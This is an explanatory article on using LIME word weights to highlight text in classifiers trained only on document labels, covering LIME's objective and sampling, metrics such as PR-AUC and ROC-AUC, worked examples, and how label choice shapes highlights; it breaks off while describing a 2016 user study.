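# Highlighting text with LIME when only document labels are available

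## Highlights, labels and the idea of getting one from the other

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. For a text, it gives each word a number, the word weight, which estimates how far that word pushed the classifier's score up or down. It finds these weights by deleting words at random and recording how the score changes. A program can then colour the words with the largest weights, so that the page looks much as if a person had highlighted it.

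A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each of several classes. For a patient's message, it might return 0.91 for "cold or flu" and 0.03 for "pregnancy". LIME explains one class at a time, so the same message can have different highlights for different classes. Developers train the classifier on many texts labelled with the right class, without having to mark which words matter. An organisation that has labelled documents but no marked passages can therefore train a classifier on them and get highlights from LIME's word weights.

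LIME was originally presented, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), as a way to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, or a classifier as a whole. In the paper's opening illustration, a classifier predicts flu, and LIME shows a doctor that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the prediction and "no fatigue" against it, so that the doctor can decide whether to trust it. Later work used LIME's output to highlight text for readers. For example, *Word-level Text Highlighting of Medical Texts for Telehealth Services* (Ozyegen, Kabe and Cevik, 2021) tried using LIME to mark up patients' messages for the doctors who answer them. A large weight on an irrelevant word helps someone auditing the classifier, because it exposes a flaw, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to read the message faster.

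### Document labels and span annotations

A document label is a class assigned to a whole text, and it doesn't show which words justify it. In a span annotation, a person marks the exact words or characters that matter. For a film review, "negative" is a document label, and the underlined phrase "two tedious hours" is a span annotation.

Document labels are often a by-product of ordinary work, such as when a moderator removes a comment or a customer leaves a two-star rating. In the telehealth study, each conversation's category came from a questionnaire that patients filled in. Span annotations rarely arise this way because few jobs require people to mark the passages behind their decisions, so somebody has to pay for them.

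DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human-marked evidence and paid people to mark evidence where it was missing. Annotators earning USD 8.50 an hour took about five minutes per film review, or roughly 70 cents per reading. Articles on clinical trials needed medical professionals, who averaged 31 minutes and USD 13 per document. Language models have since reduced this work without eliminating it. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), people took about 27 minutes per document to mark phrases at expert level from scratch, and about 11 minutes when they corrected a model's draft.

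Marking words can be faster than choosing a label, though. *ER-Test* (2022) timed crowd workers on the same 200 sentences from film reviews. On average, choosing the label took 141 seconds per sentence, marking the supporting words when the label was already known took 110, and doing both took 263. A label-only method therefore saves time mainly when the labels already exist. An organisation that has to label its documents from scratch could collect span annotations at the same time, which on short texts would take somewhat less than twice as long as labelling alone.

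### Three things a highlight can mean

Getting highlights from document labels rests on an assumption: the words that move the classifier's score are the words a reader wants marked. An invented message, with the label "cold or flu", shows how much this takes for granted:

> Sent via app: coughing badly since Tuesday, took some ibuprofen.

Suppose that most "cold or flu" messages in the training data came through the clinic's app. The classifier's score may then depend mostly on "coughing" and "app". A person who had to justify the label would underline "coughing badly". The doctor about to reply already knows the category and wants "coughing", "Tuesday" and "ibuprofen" highlighted, because the duration and the medication affect the advice. Only "coughing" appears in all three sets.

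The word "app" is a fairly realistic example. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post on the same method, describes a similar classifier that gave one newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of atheism. Deleting "Host" and "NNTP", another header word, would lower that to about 0.31. Those highlights explain the classifier very well, but a reader interested in religion would not want them.

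*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Researchers usually test the plausibility of highlights by comparing them with the words that people mark. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this agreement as only a proxy for plausibility. It also adds utility, the category for the doctor's three words, which is whether an explanation helps a user reach a concrete goal.

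None of the three guarantees another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the classifier works. Faithful highlights can also be useless. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component selects words and passes only those to a second, so the highlights show exactly which words the second component received. They trained a separate model on the positions of the highlights alone. For one such system, on film reviews with two classes, this model reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The pattern of highlights can therefore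 carry some of the information, and no reader would look for it there. The experiment does not prove that the second component uses the pattern, but nothing in the design prevents it.

The tension also appears in measurements. Sun compared several kinds of highlight and found that even the kind that did best on most properties had a trade-off between agreement with human marks and one test of faithfulness, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted text is deleted. Which property should take priority depends on the application, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues about explanations from language models. An auditor needs faithfulness most, while a highlighter for busy readers can be somewhat unfaithful if it marks the right words and nobody presents the marks as the classifier's reasons.

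Human marks can be biased too. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), the instructions for one widely used dataset asked annotators why a given answer was the most appropriate and told them to highlight the words that justified it. Such marks justify an answer the annotators already had, so they may not match what a doctor or a moderator would underline while working. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), which examined human marks in six datasets, also warns against treating them as authoritative just because people made them.

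The method therefore assumes that the classifier relies on roughly the words a person would cite for the label, and that those are the words the reader wants to find. If the first assumption fails, more or cleaner training data may help. Whether the second holds depends on the label. "Offensive" describes what a moderator is looking for, but "cold or flu" has little to do with the dates and doses another reader may want.

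### Scoring highlights on one sentence

We can check how well the highlights serve the doctor by comparing them with the words the doctor marked. The table ranks the ten words of the message by invented weights. For each rank, the last column gives the share of words up to and including that rank that the doctor marked.

| Rank | Word | Weight | Doctor marked it | Share marked so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
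| 1 | coughing | 0.30 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | app | 0.18 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | badly | 0.09 | no | 1/3 |
| 4 | ibuprofen | 0.06 | yes | 2/4 |
| 5 | via | 0.03 | no | 2/5 |
| 6 | since | 0.02 | no | 2/6 |
| 7 | Tuesday | 0.01 | yes | 3/7 |
| 8 | took | 0.00 | no | 3/8 |
| 9 | sent | −0.01 | no | 3/9 |
| 10 | some | −0.02 | no | 3/10 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the program highlights the top four words. Precision is the share of highlighted words that the doctor marked, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the doctor's words that the program highlighted, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.57. Measured against the words that justify the label, "coughing" and "badly", the same four highlights would have a recall of 1.00. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing who marked the words and for what purpose. These scores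 do not measure faithfulness, because the doctor cannot see what the classifier used.

Precision, recall and F1 all change with the threshold. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC instead score the whole ranking by moving the threshold from top to bottom. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of unwanted words that the program highlights. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen wanted word outranks a randomly chosen unwanted one. The message has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the ranking puts 15 of them in the right order, so ROC-AUC is 0.71. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is average precision, which *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) defines as the mean of the precision at the rank of each positive item.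 For "coughing", "ibuprofen" and "Tuesday" that is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/7) / 3, or 0.64.

Real documents contain far more unwanted words. Suppose we replace each of the message's seven unwanted words with ten words of the same weight, while the doctor still wants three words.

| Measure | 10 words, 3 wanted | 73 words, 3 wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Recall at 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
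| F1 at 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| False positive rate at 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PR-AUC | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The doctor now sees 22 coloured words, two of them useful, but ROC-AUC is unchanged. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show the same effect with twenty items in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. When the number of positives falls from ten to five, precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

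Many authors conclude that PR-AUC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this does not follow. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing for it. Their analysis rewrites both measures in terms of the false positive rate at a threshold t, where t is the score of a randomly drawn positive item:

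ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t]

Precision divides by the number of items that score above the threshold. Few do when the threshold is high, so false positives near the top of the ranking lower PR-AUC the most. ROC-AUC counts false positives equally wherever they occur. In the ten-word message, swapping "badly" and "ibuprofen", at ranks 3 and 4, raises ROC-AUC from 0.71 to 0.76, and so does swapping "since" and "Tuesday", at ranks 6 and 7. PR-AUC rises by 0.056 for the first swap but by only 0.024 for the second.

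The sound reason to prefer PR-AUC for a highlighter is that it gives more weight to errors at the top of the ranking, which is the only part the reader sees. An error there highlights the wrong word, while an error lower down doesn't change the highlighting. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC for information retrieval on similar grounds. They recommend ROC-AUC where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as in early screening for cancer. By the same reasoning, ROC-AUC would suit a highlighter meant to catch every mention of a drug allergy.

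Comparing PR-AUC across datasets requires care because the score expected by chance varies. A random ranking has an expected ROC-AUC of about 0.5 on any dataset, but its expected PR-AUC is roughly the share of wanted words, which is 0.30 for the short message and 0.04 for the long one. In DeYoung and colleagues' training data, that share ranges from 1.3% of the text in clinical-trial articles to 27% in short sentence pairs, so a PR-AUC of 0.30 would be impressive on the articles but close to chance on the pairs.

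The share of text marked also depends on how thorough the annotators were. The original annotators of the film reviews marked between 7% and 9% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the supporting evidence, annotators marked 19% of the text in a smaller set. Measured against the sparser marks, a program loses precision when it highlights relevant words that the annotators left unmarked. Annotators also don't fully agree with one another. Compared with the majority's marks, individual annotators reached an average F1 of 0.80 on the film reviews and only 0.62 on passages that answer yes-or-no questions.

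## How LIME gives each word a weight

The word weights in the scoring example above were invented. LIME computes real ones by running the classifier on many copies of the text with words removed, then fitting a simple formula over the words that approximates the resulting probabilities. The weights are the coefficients of that formula.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the solution of an optimisation problem. Call the text x, and let f(z) be the classifier's probability for the chosen class on any text z. LIME looks for a surrogate model g within a family G of models that a person can read, such as short linear formulas or small decision trees. The explanation is the surrogate with the lowest total of two costs:

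explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term, L, is the local error, or how far g departs from f on texts near x. The function π defines "near". It is close to 1 for texts that resemble x and close to 0 for texts that don't, so errors on distant texts hardly matter. The second term, Ω, is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of words in a linear formula. Without Ω, the best imitation might use hundreds of words, which would make it too long to read easily.

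For text, the surrogate is a linear formula over the presence of words:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here z₁ is 1 if the perturbed text still contains the first word and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for all d words. The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the word weights, and w₀, the intercept, is the surrogate's prediction for an empty text. The local error is a weighted sum of squares over the perturbed texts:

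L = sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

In this case, Ω limits the formula to at most K words. It gives an infinite penalty to any formula with more than K words and no penalty to a formula with K or fewer.

The classifier may use features other than words, such as the numerical vectors inside a neural network. LIME needs only the classifier's output, so the same procedure works for any classifier. But single-word weights then have to represent everything the classifier does, including its response to phrases and word order. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to x. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed texts and showing the result to the user.

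### The steps for a text

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the published software's default behavior. Its analysis leaves out the selection of words in step 6.

1. List the d distinct words of the text. A word that occurs three times is one entry, and deleting it removes all three occurrences.
2. Draw a number s between 1 and d, with equal chances for every value, and then delete s words at random. Repeat this for every perturbed text.
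3. Query the classifier for the probability of the chosen class on each perturbed text.
4. Give each perturbed text a sample weight of exp(−D²/(2v²)), where D is its distance from the original and v is the kernel width, which decides how fast a text loses influence as more words go missing.
5. Fit the linear formula by weighted ridge regression. This minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which discourages large coefficients.
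6. Keep at most K words and fit the formula again on those alone.

The blog post *LIME* lists "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie" among the perturbed versions of the sentence "I hate this movie". If a classifier for negative reviews scores the versions without "hate" much lower than the others, LIME gives "hate" a large positive weight.

The distance in step 4 is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The original text is a list of d ones, and a perturbed text has a zero for each of its s missing words, so the distance simplifies to D = 1 − √(1 − s/d). It depends on the share of missing words, but not on which words are missing. With the default v of 0.25, a text missing half of its words has a distance of 0.29 and a sample weight of 0.50, while a text missing nine tenths of them has a distance of 0.68 and a sample weight of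 0.02.

LIME's explanations are thus only loosely local. Because every value of s is equally likely, the average perturbed text lacks about half of its words, and a text missing half its words still gets half the original's weight. When the document is long, few texts lack only one word. With 100 distinct words and 5,000 samples, only about 50 do, so many words are never removed alone. LIME mostly estimates a word's effect by comparing texts that also differ in dozens of other words, and relies on the regression to separate their effects.

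### The 2016 paper and the software

The LIME package, which most people use, differs in several details from the algorithm in the 2016 paper. The package column follows the package's documentation and Mardaoui and Garreau's description.

| Step | 2016 paper | Package default |
|---|---|---|
| Number of perturbed texts | 15,000 in the tests on reviews | 5,000 |
| Sample weight | exp(−D²/σ²), with σ tuned by cross-validation | exp(−D²/(2v²)), with v = 0.25 |
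| Choice of words | Lasso, with K = 10 in most tests | automatic, with K = 10 |
| Final fit | least squares | ridge regression with λ = 1 |

The package's default kernel width is 25 because the code multiplies cosine distances by 100 before applying the kernel. This corresponds to v = 0.25 in the formula. The paper's σ is √2 times v, so the same kernel has a σ of about 0.35.

The paper calls its selection method K-Lasso. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty weakens, words enter the formula. K-Lasso uses the order in which they enter to choose K words, then refits their weights by ordinary least squares, so the penalty affects which words stay but not their final weights.

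The package offers Lasso only as an option. Its automatic setting uses forward selection when the user asks for six words or fewer, starting with an empty formula and repeatedly adding the word that most improves the fit. For more than six words, it fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest absolute weights. The default is ten words, so the second method is used unless the user changes the settings. Because this method ranks by absolute value, the ten can include words that count against the class, and a developer who wants ten words in favour of it may have to ask for more.

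Querying the classifier takes the most time, and that time doesn't grow with the size of the training set. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a random forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 perturbed texts.

### A worked example with four words

Consider the message "chest pain since Monday" and an invented classifier whose probability for the class "urgent" follows a known rule:

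f = 0.10 + 0.50 [pain] + 0.30 [chest][pain]

Each bracket is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 otherwise. "Pain" raises the probability by 0.50 on its own. "Chest" adds another 0.30 only if "pain" is present. "Since" and "Monday" don't change the probability. The full message has a probability of 0.90.

With four distinct words, the sampling gives the following sample weights. The last column is the share of the total weight in the regression.

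| Words removed | Different texts | Share of samples | Distance | Sample weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.87 | 58% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.02% |

A quarter of the samples are the same empty text, which has almost no influence on the result. In a document with 100 distinct words, 1% of the samples are empty.

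If we let the number of samples grow without limit and drop the ridge penalty, the regression has an exact solution:

g = −0.006 + 0.692 [pain] + 0.192 [chest] − 0.023 [since] − 0.023 [Monday]

LIME's weights rank the words sensibly and are close to zero for the two words that the classifier ignores. The next table compares the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's on the original message and some of the perturbed texts.

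| Text | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| chest pain since Monday | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| chest pain since | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| chest pain | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| pain since Monday | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| pain since | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| chest since Monday | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| since Monday | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The weight of "pain" is its own 0.50 plus 0.192 from its interaction with "chest", while "chest" gets only the 0.192. The two words get equal shares of the interaction because the term [chest][pain] is symmetric. Each share is more than half of 0.30 because a linear formula has to use one number for an effect that varies. Adding "chest" raises the probability by 0.30 if "pain" is present and by nothing if it is absent. The compromise of 0.192 is 64% of 0.30, close to the proportion of perturbed texts that contain "pain", which is 62% when the texts are weighted by their influence on the regression.

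The small negative weights correct an error that this compromise causes. A linear formula scores texts with only "chest" or only "pain", such as "pain since Monday", too high because it adds part of the interaction effect, which requires both words. Weighted by sample weight, those texts contain an average of 1.4 of the two unused words, "since" and "Monday", compared with 0.8 for texts with both "chest" and "pain". Subtracting a little for each unused word therefore improves the overall fit. A small negative weight does not necessarily mean that the classifier counts the word as evidence against the class.

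For the original message, the surrogate predicts 0.83 where the classifier gives 0.90. Drawing more samples would not close this gap, because no linear formula can reproduce the interaction. For the version of LIME that explains tables of numbers, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that the surrogate's local error does not in general shrink to zero. The package also returns R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Here R² is 0.96, so a surrogate can fit well overall and still be off by 0.07 on the text the user wants explained.

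A word's weight only approximates how much the probability drops when that word is deleted. The blog post *LIME* estimates the probability after a deletion by subtracting the word's weight from the original probability. For "pain", this gives 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21, but the classifier's actual probability without "pain" is 0.10. For "chest", it gives 0.71, but the actual probability is 0.60. The estimates correctly show that both deletions lower the probability and that deleting "pain" lowers it more, but they understate both drops by about 0.11.

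The package's settings would change these figures slightly. With 5,000 samples, the ridge penalty would lower the weight of "pain" from 0.692 to about 0.690. Mardaoui and Garreau ignore the penalty in their analysis because it is summed over only a few dozen words, while the squared error is summed over thousands of samples. Limiting the number of words has a larger effect. If the user asked for two words, the package would drop "since" and "Monday" and refit, which would give weights of about 0.70 and 0.20 and a prediction of 0.86 for the full message. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same text rarely give exactly the same weights.

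### What the weights measure

The exact solution for "chest pain since Monday" comes from a general result by Mardaoui and Garreau. They prove that the word weights converge to fixed values as the number of perturbed texts grows, and they give a formula for those values. LIME is estimating these values, which depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. One of the settings, the kernel width, can even reverse the sign of a weight. The proof requires a number of samples that grows with the ninth power of d, so the theorem gives no useful guide to how many samples are enough.

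Their formula leads to a simple account of the ranking. For each word, take all the perturbed texts that still contain it and average the classifier's probabilities, counting each text by its sample weight. Call this average M. The difference between the weights of words j and k is then

w_j − w_k = C × (M_j − M_k)

where C is a positive constant that depends only on d and v. In the example, M is 0.766 for "pain", 0.542 for "chest" and 0.446 for each of the other two words, and C is 2.24. The difference between "pain" and "chest" is 2.24 × 0.224, or 0.50, which matches the weights above. With enough samples, LIME therefore ranks words by how high the classifier scores the texts that keep them. A highlighter that only needs the order could skip the regression and compute these averages.

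The weights are also linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, each word's weight is the sum of its weights for the two functions. The worked example used this property. The constant 0.10 contributes nothing to any word's weight, the term 0.50 [pain] contributes 0.50 to the weight of "pain", and the interaction contributes the rest. A random forest's probability is an average over many decision trees, so its LIME weights are the average of the weights for the individual trees. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed the linearity with two random forests, where the weights for the sum matched the sums of the separate weights apart from sampling noise.

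This makes decision trees useful for checking whether LIME does what people expect. For example, a rule might return 1 if a text contains every word in some set and 0 otherwise. If the set has one word, that word gets a weight of exactly 1 and all other words get 0. If the set has more words, they get large weights and all other words get weights close to zero. In a long text with the default kernel width, the formula gives about 0.63 to each word of a two-word rule and about 0.43 to each word of a three-word rule.

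Mardaoui and Garreau also consider a small tree that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Written as a formula, the tree is

[food] + [about][everything] − [food][about][everything]

In a long text, adding up the weights for the three terms gives "food" a weight of about 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, while "about" and "everything" each get roughly 0.63 − 0.43 = 0.20. "Food" ranks highest because the tree tests it first and can reach a prediction from that word alone. In 100 runs of the default software on a review with 35 distinct words, the weights agreed closely with the theory, and those of words the tree doesn't test stayed near zero.

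However, highlighting words by their weights can miss evidence that depends on several words occurring together. Suppose a classifier adds 0.30 to the probability for one word and another 0.30 when three other words occur together. The single word gets a weight of 0.30, but each of the three gets only about 0.13. A threshold of 0.20 would highlight the single word and none of the other three, although the combination adds the same amount to the probability.

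Mardaoui and Garreau left more complex classifiers to future work. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) studies a small neural network with a single attention layer, the component that determines how much each word contributes to the network's representation of the text. It derives an approximate formula for LIME's word weights, which assumes, among other things, that no word occurs twice. The formula still matches the output of LIME with default settings very well. For this network, LIME compares a word's contribution with that of the placeholder that replaces it when it is removed. If the two are about equal, the word's weight is near zero, even if the network attends to the word. The result is encouraging because the network is highly non-linear, but the network is much smaller than the neural classifiers people use in practice.

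### Reading the weights off a linear classifier

Many text classifiers are linear models built on TF-IDF, a word score that is high when the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. The version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse multiplies the number of times a word occurs by its rarity:

rarity = log((N + 1) / (N_j + 1)) + 1

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and N_j is the number that contain word j. A final step divides the scores in each document by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1. A linear classifier then multiplies each word's TF-IDF score by a coefficient learned in training and adds up the results.

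For such a classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau show that

word weight ≈ 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF

The factor is greater than 1 because the final step in computing TF-IDF scales up the scores of the words that remain after LIME deletes others. A remaining word therefore counts for more in a typical perturbed text than in the original. The derivation assumes that the kernel is infinitely wide and that no single word dominates the document. Mardaoui and Garreau were surprised that the formula still agreed well with 100 runs at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words. The value of 1.36 is approximate, and a direct calculation for a long text with the default kernel gives about 1.31.

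The exact factor doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every word. Suppose "refund" has a coefficient of 2.0 and a TF-IDF of 0.30, and "broken" has a coefficient of 3.0 and a TF-IDF of 0.10. The products are 0.60 and 0.30, so "refund" ranks higher, and LIME would give weights of roughly 0.82 and 0.41. A developer with a linear classifier can therefore compute its highlights with one multiplication per word instead of 5,000 queries per document, which also avoids the random variation between runs. LIME is more useful for a classifier whose parameters are harder to relate to words, or one that the developer can query but not inspect.

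The formula is less exact for most linear text classifiers, however, because they return probabilities. Logistic regression computes a linear score and then converts it to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The formula applies to the score, while LIME normally receives the probability. Suppose the score starts at −3 and rises by 4 if the text contains "refund" and by another 4 if it contains "broken". With both words, the probability is 0.99. Removing one lowers it to 0.73, and removing the other as well lowers it to 0.05. Each deletion lowers the score by 4, but the first lowers the probability by 0.26 and the second by 0.68. A word can therefore look less important when the text contains plenty of other evidence for the same class.

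This conversion preserves the ranking of the words better than the sizes of their weights. Suppose the classifier uses only the presence of words, and take any perturbed text that contains word j but not word k. Replacing j with k leaves the number of deletions unchanged, and therefore the sample weight too. The version containing the word with the larger coefficient always has the higher probability. With enough samples, LIME must therefore rank words in the order of their coefficients, however strongly the logistic function distorts the scores. TF-IDF weakens this guarantee, because swapping two words also changes the common factor. A highlighter that marks the top few words should still give similar results whether it uses the linear products or LIME's weights. If it uses a fixed threshold instead, the results can differ considerably, because the products and LIME's weights are on different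 scales.

### The 2016 test of recall

Long before these formulas existed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they could inspect. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labeled positive or negative. For each set, they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on 1,600 reviews and restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words. For each of the remaining 400 reviews, they used LIME to pick ten words and measured recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that LIME picked. Average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews.

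"Why Should I Trust You?" compared LIME with two other methods. One approximated the whole classifier with a single smooth function and picked the words to which that function was most sensitive. Its recall was low overall. The other greedily removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed or it had removed ten. It did about as well as the first on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect. In the restaurant review tree, for example, if a review contains "food", "about" and "everything", deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so trying one deletion at a time finds nothing. LIME deletes several words at once and gives weight to all three.

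The test is good evidence that LIME finds the words that a simple classifier uses, but the conditions favoured LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned the settings by cross-validation and used three times as many samples as the package's current default. They asked for ten words when the classifiers never used more than ten for a review, and recall does not penalise wrong words. If a classifier used only four words, LIME could return those four and six irrelevant ones, and still score 100% even though a highlighter would colour all ten. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that the weights behave well for the two types of classifier tested, so the result is weaker evidence about large neural networks. The test also did not use any human marks. It measured only faithfulness to the classifier, and a classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" could have produced the same recall.

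## Choosing the labels and the classifier

LIME can show which words a classifier uses, but the training labels determine which words are useful to it. A classifier learns whatever separates one class from the others, so a word that is equally common in every class gets no weight, even if a reader wants to find it.

### How the other class changes the highlights

The message "Coughing, fever since Tuesday" belongs to the class "cold or flu". A clinic could train one classifier to tell this class from "stomach bug" and another to tell it from "billing". The table gives invented figures for the share of messages in each class that contain each word. The last two columns give the weights LIME would assign for "cold or flu" with its default kernel and unlimited samples.

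| Word | Cold or flu | Stomach bug | Billing | Weight against stomach bug | Weight against billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coughing | 60% | 3% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| fever | 40% | 40% | 1% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| since | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Tuesday | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Both are naive Bayes classifiers. They start from even odds and, for each word in the message, multiply the odds by the ratio of the word's frequencies in the two classes. "Coughing" is 20 times as common in "cold or flu" as in "stomach bug", so it raises the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. "Fever" has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. When the other class is "billing", the ratio for "fever" is 40, so it gets almost as much weight as "coughing". The message and its label are the same in both cases, but only the classifier that uses "billing" would highlight "fever".

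Neither classifier helps a doctor who wants to see "Tuesday", because people mention days of the week whatever they are writing about. The weight of 0.04 that LIME gives "Tuesday" is a side effect of its linear formula, and "since" gets the same weight.

### Choosing labels and the class to explain

For LIME to highlight "Tuesday", the clinic needs a label that depends on that word, such as "says when the symptoms began", with yes and no as the classes. Somebody then has to relabel the messages, and could mark the relevant words at the same time.

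Regrouping existing labels requires no new labelling. If the clinic merges "cold or flu" and "stomach bug" into "illness" and trains a classifier to separate that from "billing", "fever" becomes useful again. Highlights show what is distinctive about a message when the classes are narrow and have similar neighbours, and its general subject when the classes are broad and have dissimilar ones. The two classes should otherwise be as alike as possible in source, length and format, because the classifier will also use any other difference between them.

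People also mark different words depending on the alternative. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark words in 100 short biographies from five medical occupations. They asked some annotators why the person was described as, say, a surgeon, and others why the person was described as a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators marked eight words on average for the first question and four for the second. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the first question, presumably because a physician has one too.

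Some labels are hard to highlight. In the same study, people agreed most about which words identify a dentist and least about which identify a physician, and the best classifier also scored higher on dentists (F1 of 0.98) than on physicians (0.80). Dentists' biographies always contained specialised words such as "dental", whereas only half of the physicians' contained "medical" or "medicine". Labels defined by the absence of something are harder still. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) used a hate-speech dataset in which the "normal" class has no marks, and a set of tweets in which the marks for "neutral" usually cover the whole text. With such labels, a highlighter should explain only the class that has evidence of its own.

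With two classes, choosing which one to explain changes only the signs of the weights. The two probabilities add up to 1 and LIME's weights are linear in the classifier's probabilities, so a word with a weight of 0.30 for "offensive" has −0.30 for "not offensive". With more classes, explaining one in effect compares it with all the others together, and each word's weights add up to zero across the classes. Suppose "fever" has weights of 0.20 for "cold or flu", 0.19 for "stomach bug" and −0.39 for "billing". Explaining "cold or flu" would highlight "fever". To find out why the classifier prefers "cold or flu" to "stomach bug", the developer can subtract the second weight from the first, which leaves 0.01. This requires no new queries if LIME returns weights for all the words.

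Choosing the alternative takes judgment, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, and people disagree about how to do it even in everyday explanations. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) instead starts from a given word and shows which label it supports and against which alternative. The choice may matter less than the examples suggest when the classifier stays the same. Eberle and colleagues computed highlights with and without a named alternative, using methods that need access to the network's internals. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.9 for the language model RoBERTa, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, another language model. They did not retrain the models on different classes, the step that changed the weight of "fever" in the table.

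If the documents already have labels, as in an archive, it makes sense to explain the known label, even when the classifier predicts a different one. For new documents, the developer can explain the predicted class or always explain the class the reader is looking for.

### The newsgroup classifier

The newsgroup classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting" shows how badly training data can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on part of 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from online discussion groups. It did very well on unseen posts, but these came from the same groups and had the same headers. According to the blog post *LIME*, "Posting" occurred in almost 20% of the test posts but in only two of the test posts about Christianity. Removing the headers wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because the classifier also learned to use the names of people who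 posted often.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from web directories and curated lists to estimate how well their classifier would work on text from other sources. They also trained a second classifier of the same type after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Unseen newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
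| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little that applied outside the newsgroups, even though anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked it.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether lay people could do better by looking at highlights. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six words per explanation, and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. The test had four versions, with 100 workers each. The explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy method that removes one influential word after another, and the documents were chosen either at random or by an algorithm called submodular pick.

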